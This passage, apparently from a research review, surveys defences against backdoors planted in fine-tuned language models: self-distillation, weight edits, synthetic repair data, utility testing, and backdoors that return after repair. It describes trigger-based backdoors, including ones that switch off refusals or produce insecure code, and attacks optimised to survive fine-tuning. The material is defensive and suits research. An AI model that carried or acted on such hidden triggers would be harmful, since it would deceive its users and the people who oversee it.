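| Module switching | At least one model for a related task | 20 to 50 clean examples per class | That the backdoors mostly differ |

A well-known base model is usually easy to get, but the defender needs the right one. A medical model might come from a general assistant that was fine-tuned from Llama. Mixing the medical model with the assistant would preserve any backdoor planted in the assistant, while mixing it with the original Llama would also undo the assistant's training. The base model also doesn't help against a backdoor planted during pretraining.

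Proxy models are plentiful for popular tasks. Tong and colleagues counted 74 LLaMA-7B models and 262 BERT models on Hugging Face trained on just one dataset, the film reviews in SST-2. But probably nobody has published a second model fine-tuned on the invented company's support logs. The defender could find a general assistant with the same architecture, but it would cover only the public instruction set and not the support work.

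A proxy can also share the backdoor it is meant to remove. The most useful proxy is trained on the same task as the suspect model, so it may well have been trained on the same public dataset. If someone had poisoned that dataset, both models would respond to the same trigger, even if the people who trained them never coordinated. An attacker could also do this deliberately by uploading several versions of a model with the same backdoor. Li, Arora and colleagues tested such cases and found that switching modules held up better than averaging, which needs more models.

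The proxy may also introduce its own backdoor. Tong and colleagues say their method is robust to untrustworthy proxies, which seems plausible when the search takes only a few modules from the proxy. But the score measures attack success on the suspect model's poisoned data, so it doesn't detect the proxy's trigger if the chosen modules carry it.

### The suspect model as its own teacher

The clearest demonstration of self-distillation, in which the suspect model supplies the answers to untriggered prompts, is in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, on models that write by filling in masked positions. The teacher, a frozen copy with weights $\theta_0$, and the student start out identical, and training minimises

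$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau(x))\big) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

summed over the positions in the answer. The two terms correspond to the two conditions for removal. Both use only the predictions for a completely masked answer, so the teacher doesn't have to write anything out.

The repair trained only a LoRA adapter, for 600 steps on 512 Alpaca prompts without answers. Across 40 backdoored models, average ASR fell from 95% to 1%. The highest ASR after repair was 5%, for a backdoor that switched off refusals. Another language model's average rating of the quality of ordinary answers went from 3.57 to 3.56 out of 5. Earlier work on both tested attacks had found that fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoors in place.

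Self-distillation replaces the missing answers, but the defender must know the trigger. Without it, the student and the teacher have the same weights and receive the same prompts, so both loss terms are exactly zero and training changes nothing.

The study finds the trigger by masking each token of an incoming prompt in turn. It measures how much this changes the predicted answer, and multiplies the result by

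$$\frac{p_{\text{alone}}}{p_{\text{alone}} + p_{\text{context}}},$$

where $p_{\text{context}}$ is the probability the model gives the token from the rest of the prompt, and $p_{\text{alone}}$ is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. A trigger should have a large effect on the answer while having little to do with the words around it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean prompts, this caught 99.3% of triggered ones, and it usually pointed to the right token.

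The test relies on filling in any position in the text, which models that write from left to right can't do directly. It also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so the defender has to wait for someone to use the backdoor or already have a record of its use. The repair that follows doesn't require a masked model.

Partially resetting the student, as Pang and colleagues did with image classifiers, avoids the need for a trigger. The reset makes the student differ from the teacher, so it has to relearn its task, but training on unlabelled images without the trigger does little to restore the backdoor. The method also worked with images from outside the categories the classifier had learned. Even for an unfamiliar image, a classifier outputs a full set of probabilities, which contains some information about how it divides up its categories.

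A language model has far more to relearn, and resetting a large part of it could destroy abilities that a few hundred prompts would never exercise. A smaller reset, such as Li and Kim's reset of MLP channels, seems more promising. The suspect model could presumably supply the answers for the training that follows.

A trainer who still has the poisoned dataset can use self-distillation without finding the trigger, because the dataset already contains it. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that take images as well as text. It masks the parts of each image that most influence the answer, which tends to stop the backdoor from firing. The suspect model's answers to the masked images replace the responses in the training data. The model is then fine-tuned on the original images with these new responses, so any triggers are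 now paired with ordinary answers.

This method needs no other model or dataset, and the trainer doesn't have to decide which examples were poisoned. The text equivalent might be to delete or reword the most influential parts of each prompt before the model answers. That would probably work for the trigger "Current year 2023". A trigger made of style or grammar would be harder to remove because it is spread over the whole prompt.

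### Rebuilding the missing data

A defender without in-domain data could try to make some. Chen and colleagues did this for the emotion-labelling task. They wrote or chose five representative examples by hand and had GPT-5 generate 1,600 more from them. They then trained the small clean model in Lethe on these instead of the customer's data.

| Data for the small clean model | ASR after repair | Accuracy after repair |
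|---|---|---|
| 1,600 original examples | 3.1% | 92.9% |
| 1,600 examples from GPT-5 | 6.7% | 86.2% |

The backdoored model had an accuracy of 91.3%, so the synthetic data removed most of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by five percentage points. Chen and colleagues call the two results comparable, which is fair for the ASR but generous for the accuracy. The task was also very easy to imitate, since anyone can describe it in a sentence and its answers are six words. By contrast, the defender of the invented company's model would have to describe support logs they had never seen.

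The defender could prompt the suspect model for data. Because it learned from the logs, it might be able to write plausible customer questions about the company's products and answer them. The questions would probably be less faithful than the answers, because the SFT loss is computed only on responses and doesn't directly train the model to write prompts. Even loose imitations could help by showing the defender that the model does customer support and what sort of requests it handles.

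If the suspect model answered its own questions, any that contained the trigger could put poison back into the data. If the trigger appeared as often as in the running example's training data, about 50 of every thousand generated answers would open with "You are stupid", which the defender would easily notice. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% there would be about five poisoned answers, and the defender might overlook them all if the triggered response were a subtly insecure program. Having a different model answer the suspect model's questions would avoid this, but would lose whatever the suspect model had learned about answering them.

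Generated text may also reveal the trigger. If the same odd phrase appears in several generated questions and is followed each time by the same strange answer, the defender can insert it into other prompts to test whether it activates the backdoor. A confirmed trigger would be more useful than the rest of the generated data, because the defender could then use OSFT.

A defender with the clean base model has another source of information in the difference $\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}$, which records the combined effect of all the fine-tuning. For a candidate example $z$ from some public collection, they could compute

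$$-\nabla L_z(\theta_{\text{base}}) \cdot (\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where $L_z$ is the loss on that example. A high value means that training the base model on $z$ would push its weights towards the suspect model's. Ranking public text in this way could find examples that resemble the fine-tuning mixture, though it can't recover private records that have no public counterpart.

The difference includes the effect of the poison, so poisoned examples would score well too. This matters if the public collection contains the dataset that the attacker altered. Otherwise, the collection would not pair "Current year 2023" with the insult, and the selected examples would probably be clean. The suspect model would also predict these examples well, so they would be a poor choice for plain SFT. They would be more useful for preserving and testing the model's ordinary abilities while another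 method removed the backdoor.

### Repair without any data

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) describes a method for removing backdoors from classifiers without any clean or poisoned examples. When a network is trained to do worse on random data ("unlearning"), the neurons whose weights change most tend to be those that change most when it unlearns poisoned data. The defender can therefore have the network unlearn random data and then delete the neurons that changed most, which removes the backdoor. Deleting them also lowers ordinary accuracy, so the method then fuses the pruned network with the original, using optimal transport to pair their neurons so that the total difference between pairs is as small as possible.

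*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) removes backdoors and the effects of wrong labels by subtracting a direction from the weights, without the original training data. This is less strict than having no data at all, because the method still needs a way to find the direction. In its tests on CLIP, a model that links images to text, subtracting a random direction did not repair the effects of wrong labels.

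These results concern classifiers and image models. A language model that writes free text is harder to repair. A classifier has a short list of possible outputs, so a repair can fuse or subtract weights without having to preserve much else. For large language models, *Plato's Form* (2026) proposes a service that keeps a pool of backdoor vectors and uses them to purify models that customers submit. The customer may not need clean data for the model's task, but the service needs data to build the pool. The study compares pools with and without vectors from related tasks, so the question of whether in-domain data is needed also applies to the service.

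For a generative model with a known base, there is one repair that requires no examples at all. The defender can shrink everything that fine-tuning changed:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-t)(\theta - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $t=1$ restores the base model, which removes the backdoor if the base is clean but also removes all the fine-tuning. At some smaller $t$, the trigger may stop working while much of the useful training remains. The formula doesn't determine that value, so the defender would have to measure how much of the backdoor and how much of the model's ordinary ability survive at each setting, and both measurements require data.

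## Checking the result and counting the damage

After a repair, the defender has to find out whether the backdoor still works and whether the model can still do its job. Both checks need data that a defender without in-domain examples is likely to lack. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the defender needs the trigger and prompts to insert it into. Most defenders don't know the trigger, and they may not have suitable prompts either. The secret-key backdoor that Kim and colleagues planted fires only on coding requests, so its ASR on general instructions would be about zero even before a repair. If a backdoor in the invented company's model approves refunds, it may fire only on support questions, which the defender doesn't have.

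Li and colleagues always tested with the real trigger on prompts from the model's own fine-tuning dataset, so they faced neither problem. A defender without in-domain data couldn't have measured the paper's near-zero attack success rates.

Choosing the settings for a repair is also hard without the trigger. When Li and Kim repaired a Mistral adapter, ASR was 53.27% after they suppressed two attention heads along with the MLP channels, 23.23% with four heads, and 8.12% with eight. A defender who couldn't measure ASR would have no obvious reason to prefer eight heads to two. Li and Kim note that the best share of MLP channels to reset also varies between models and tasks.

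### How a model can pass MMLU and lose a skill

The usual substitute for in-domain utility tests is a public benchmark such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Guessing scores about 25%. A model only has to pick the right letter to do well, so the score doesn't measure whether it can write a working program or a helpful reply to a customer.

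Li and Kim's results for Llama-2-7B-Chat show how much this can hide. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades out of 10.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 46.35 | 22.97 | 6.27 |
| With an insult backdoor | 46.67 | 13.57 | 3.52 |
| After Fine-Pruning, all weights | 46.96 | 12.73 | 5.32 |
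| After Li and Kim's repair, all weights | 43.96 | 17.63 | 5.68 |
| After Li and Kim's repair, adapter only | 46.81 | 20.92 | 5.56 |

The attack reduced the model's maths score by about two fifths, while its MMLU score rose slightly. By MMLU alone, Fine-Pruning would be the best repair in the table, but it left the model worse at maths than the attack had. Li and Kim's full-weight repair has the lowest MMLU score but a considerably better maths score.

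A repair can damage some abilities much more than others. When Li and Kim reset 2% of MLP channels instead of 1%, the model's MMLU score fell by half a point, from 44.72 to 44.25, but its GSM8K score fell by seven points, from 19.62 to 12.63. At 3%, the GSM8K score was back up to 17.63, so part of the drop at 2% was probably chance.

GSM8K is publicly available, but no public benchmark covers the invented company's refund rules or product names. A model could forget all of them without its MMLU score dropping. The defender, who has never seen the support logs, may not know which questions to ask.

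### Utility in the 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues measured utility only with MMLU and ARC, a school science exam. They didn't test the repaired models on prompts like those in the fine-tuning data. The table gives each model's MMLU score before repair, then the percentage-point change after repair.

| Method | Repair data | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
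|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before repair | none | 40.20 | 47.81 | 49.77 | 50.46 |
| SFT | same dataset | +0.98 | +1.12 | +0.34 | −0.36 |
| SFT | other dataset | +7.21 | −1.02 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| OSFT | same dataset | −0.91 | −0.17 | +0.36 | +0.55 |
| OSFT | other dataset | +2.38 | −4.48 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| SANDE | same dataset | −2.14 | −2.78 | −0.20 | −1.38 |
| SANDE | other dataset | +3.09 | −3.49 | −1.61 | −2.91 |
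| SANDE-P | same dataset | −2.51 | −4.47 | −2.08 | −3.36 |
| SANDE-P | other dataset | +1.56 | −6.54 | −2.45 | −3.06 |
| NAD | same dataset | −1.55 | −1.33 | −1.65 | −0.68 |
| NAD | other dataset | +1.01 | −6.09 | −2.90 | −2.12 |
| Fine-mixing | same dataset | −3.25 | −2.43 | −1.08 | −1.45 |
| Fine-mixing | other dataset | +2.55 | −5.62 | −0.87 | −1.77 |

For the Llama2 model fine-tuned on OpenOrca, the source of the repair data seems to matter a lot. OSFT lowered its score by 0.17 points (about 24 questions) with OpenOrca examples and by 4.48 points with Alpaca examples. But for the Llama2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, every method did better with OpenOrca data, and plain SFT raised its score by 7.21 points.

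That rise is probably not a sign of a harmless repair. Before any repair, the OpenOrca model scored 47.81 on MMLU, 75.67 on the easy ARC set and 58.95 on the harder one. After SFT on 10,000 OpenOrca examples, the Alpaca model scored nearly the same, at 47.41, 75.46 and 58.96. Ten thousand examples can hardly have taught it that much law and physics, so they more likely taught it to handle exam questions, which resemble many of the tasks in OpenOrca. Its answers to Alpaca-style instructions may have changed just as much. By the definition of removal, a repaired model should answer ordinary prompts as it did before, so a jump of this size is a warning sign.

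By the same reasoning, the 4.48-point loss looks less like damage from removing the backdoor. Alpaca seems to prepare models for exams less well than OpenOrca does, and OSFT on Alpaca moved the OpenOrca model's score a little over halfway down to the Alpaca model's score.

Plain SFT on the same examples is a rough control for this because it uses the same prompts and answers without the trigger. On Alpaca examples, SFT lowered the OpenOrca model's score by only 1.02 points, so OSFT ended 3.46 points below SFT. For the Alpaca model repaired with OpenOrca, OSFT ended 4.83 points below SFT. On Qwen1.5, the gaps were 0.26 and 0.08 points. Inserting the trigger therefore seems to have lowered Llama2's scores by several points and barely affected Qwen1.5's.

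The learning rate could explain this. If the SFT baseline reused the learning rates that planted the backdoors, OSFT trained Llama2 at four times SFT's rate and Qwen1.5 at the same rate. A defender could then avoid most of the loss by lowering the rate, but without the trigger they couldn't tell whether the training had still removed the backdoor.

Small differences in the table may mean nothing. In a separate test on the Alpaca model, Li and colleagues varied the position of SANDE's soft prompt in the input, and the MMLU score after repair ranged from 41.94 to 43.92. If the prompt's position can shift the score by about two points, SANDE's half-point advantage over Fine-mixing on this model is weak evidence that it performs better.

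Li and colleagues describe the harm from their methods as minimal, which is fair for OSFT on Qwen1.5. SANDE, which learns a substitute for the trigger, did more harm. With Alpaca data, it lowered the OpenOrca Llama2 model's score by 7.79 points on the easy ARC set and 8.53 on the harder one. Qwen1.5 was sturdier, but when they repaired Qwen1.5 models with four other pairs of trigger and response, SANDE still lowered MMLU scores by 2.26 to 2.80 points, while OSFT lowered them by at most 0.87.

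### Relearning a removed backdoor

A low ASR shows that the trigger doesn't work now, but the model may still retain some of what the attacker taught it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers that various methods had repaired. They trained the classifiers for five passes on 1,000 images, including a few poisoned ones (fewer than 1% of the number used in the original attack). For two of the best methods, ASR rose back to about 82% and 85% on average.

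Classifiers that never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, so the poisoned images alone weren't enough to plant one. ASR also stayed low in classifiers repaired with the real trigger and correct labels, the image version of OSFT. Min and colleagues found that this repair had moved the weights further from the backdoored model than the other repairs had, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that ordinary repairs stop too soon.

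They also reactivated backdoors without changing the weights, by training a small network to add faint patterns to triggered images. The first version fooled clean classifiers too, so it was partly exploiting ordinary weaknesses. They had to penalize the network for fooling clean classifiers before they could use the test to learn much about leftover backdoors.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed test of whether backdoors return in repaired language models. Fu and Gao planted backdoors in LoRA adapters, repaired them by editing the weights, and then trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples. After one pass over those examples, the attack success rate (ASR) returned to 92–100% for most of the edits tested, including Fine-Pruning and NEEDLE. After two passes, it was 100% for all of the existing single-round edits.

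The clean base model also reached 100% after two passes, but was still at 0% after one. On this evidence, a repaired model differs from one that never had a backdoor by a single pass over five examples. But the loss on the poisoned examples is evidence that something survived the repair. During the first pass, it was 0.399 for a repaired model and 2.270 for a fresh adapter, so the repaired model already predicted the attacker's response fairly well.

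Fu and Gao give a mechanism for this. An adapter adds $BA$ to a weight matrix. The edit finds a direction $u$ in which the trigger pushes the output and removes it from $B$:

$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

The matrix $A$ stays as it was and can still respond to the trigger. Let $z$ be the input to the adapter on a poisoned example and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Up to a constant, the gradient for $B'$ along the erased direction is

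$$u^{\top}\nabla_{B'} L = \mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}g)\,(Az)^{\top}\big].$$

This is usually not zero, so the first training step starts to restore the erased direction. A fresh adapter also has a non-zero gradient of the same form, because LoRA normally initializes $A$ randomly and $B$ to zero. The size of the gradient matters, and Fu and Gao measured gradients along the erased direction at 27 to 31 times the level expected by chance.

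Their own repair removes several directions from both matrices but keeps those that clean data uses. It held ASR near 0% after the first pass. After the second, ASR was 25% on 12 prompts but 43% on 50 prompts with three random seeds, which is a good reason to distrust results from only 12 prompts.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar relearning in models that take images and text. Fifty poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR in models treated with older defences, and the proposed method slowed the relearning considerably. The comparison doesn't include a model that was clean from the start, so it can't show how close the method came to complete removal.

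Relearning helps a deliberate attacker little, because someone who can train the model on poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a clean model almost as easily. Accidental relearning seems the more realistic danger. Suppose all 500 poisoned examples in the invented company's mixture are in its 30,000 support logs. If the company fine-tunes the repaired model on those logs again, about five in every 300 examples will be poisoned. A full pass would probably give even a clean model the backdoor, but a short update might restore it only in the repaired model.

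Li and colleagues didn't retrain their repaired models on poisoned examples to test whether they would relearn the backdoor. The image results suggest that models repaired with OSFT would resist relearning fairly well. There is less reason to expect this of SANDE, because it never uses the real trigger. A relearning test also requires the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know it can't run the test on their own model.

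### Attackers who plan for the repair

Most of the ASRs after repair come from attacks that weren't designed to survive that particular repair. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares an ordinary backdoor with backdoors whose triggers the attacker optimised to persist through fine-tuning. On a film-review task, clean fine-tuning cut the ordinary backdoor's ASR to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in Llama 3.2 1B, but the optimised backdoors remained effective. A defender who had tested only the ordinary backdoor would have concluded that clean fine-tuning worked.

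The defence in *Plato's Form* did better in the paper's own adaptive test, in which the attacker knows that the defender will suppress a backdoor direction and strengthens the backdoor in advance to compensate. A 20% increase in strength left the model usable, but the defence still neutralised the backdoor. A 50% increase lowered accuracy on the emotion-labelling task to 48.3%, and doubling the strength made the model incoherent.

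This result deserves some caution because the same people designed the defence and the attack. Besides making a backdoor stronger, an attacker could try to move it in a different direction from those in the defender's pool.

Iwahana and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks. They argue that adapting to their method would be difficult because the defender plants the known backdoor only after receiving the model. The attacker therefore can't know in advance which trigger the defender will choose, but the method and its code are public, so an attacker can practise against many triggers before releasing a model.

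### Compute and access

Compared with these testing problems, the cost of running a repair is modest.

| Repair | Fine-tuning runs | Defender's examples | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFT | 1 | 10,000 clean pairs | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| SANDE | 2, one for the soft prompt and one for the model | 10,000 clean pairs | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Iwahana and colleagues, jailbreaks | 2 | 200 harmful answers and 200 refusals, plus safety examples | $10^{-4}$, adapter |
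| Li and Kim | 13 | 500 clean pairs per variant, 200 for the final repair | $10^{-5}$ for all weights, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for an adapter (final repair) |
| Fu and Gao, simplest edit | 0 | 12 clean prompts | none |

SANDE took 40 minutes on Llama2-7b, using one H800, an Nvidia data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. It took half as long on the smaller Qwen1.5-4b. Fu and Gao's edit took under five seconds, but the backdoor came back quickly.

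Li and Kim's method requires twelve training runs before the repair itself, to make six pairs of poisoned and clean copies, but the runs are short. One pass through the data for all twelve covers 9,000 examples in total, fewer than SANDE uses in one pass. Storage may be a bigger problem than compute for a defender who trains all the weights, because twelve copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 160 GB at the usual 16-bit precision.

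Limited access rules out more methods than cost does. A defender who has only an adapter can use Li and Kim's method, but Li and Kim left CROW out of their adapter-only tests, where the defender can't read the model's activations. A customer of a fine-tuning service could upload examples to run OSFT, or to plant a backdoor and train it away, but the service might well reject 200 harmful answers. The customer can't learn a soft prompt or reset channels, because both require access to the weights.

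### Tests a defender can still run

Invented triggers are the most direct substitute for the real one. The defender inserts odd strings, unusual styles and fixed sentence patterns into prompts and looks for changes in behaviour. A change can reveal a backdoor even if the defender hasn't found the real trigger. For example, "BadMagic" would have exposed the Llama model whose hidden trigger was a long random string, because it made that model comply with many more harmful prompts.

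A negative result means much less. After Iwahana and colleagues repaired the Llama model with the Shakespearean trigger, "BadMagic" worked on none of the 99 test prompts, but the real trigger still worked on seven. Statistically, zero out of 99 rules out a success rate above about 3% for that trigger on that kind of prompt. It doesn't limit the success rate of any other trigger, and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word phrases that could be triggers.

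The test is least reliable when the defender reuses a trigger from the repair. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a document-retrieval model in which the defender's planted association fell from 100% to 0% while the original backdoor persisted. Even a test with a real trigger can miss other backdoors in the same model. When Huang and colleagues removed one known backdoor from agents that had several, eight of the 60 others remained.

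**Comparison with the suspect model** needs only ordinary prompts. The defender can compute the average KL divergence between the suspect and repaired models' predictions on these prompts. A large value is a sign of damage, including damage that a higher exam score would hide. But a low value isn't evidence that the backdoor is gone, because an untouched copy of the suspect model would score zero. The result also applies only to the kinds of prompts in the sample.

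Reading the prompts on which the two models differ most may be more useful. If the defender has real conversations and one contains the trigger, a successful repair should make that prompt stand out. The defender could then look for the trigger in it.

**Small task samples written by hand** are the only one of these tests aimed at the specialist skill. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so a single score could easily miss a five-point loss. Giving both models the same questions makes a loss easier to detect. Suppose the models differ on six questions, and the suspect model gets all six right while the repaired model gets them wrong. If the models were equally good, the chance of a 6–0 split in either direction would be 1 in 32. The sample reflects what its writer thinks the work involves, so the invented company's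 defender would do better to ask the support staff to write the questions.

**Watching the model in use** can catch a backdoor that the other tests missed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compared the attention patterns of different heads in backdoored Llama2 models. With one simple backdoor, the most similar 1% of head pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.91 on clean inputs and above 0.99 on triggered ones. A defender could flag prompts that cause such a jump and use them to repair the model again. This requires access to the attention weights, and it can't find a backdoor until someone triggers it. Jin and colleagues' own repair method, which is based on this similarity, also left attack success rates of 11% to 22% in a BERT review classifier.
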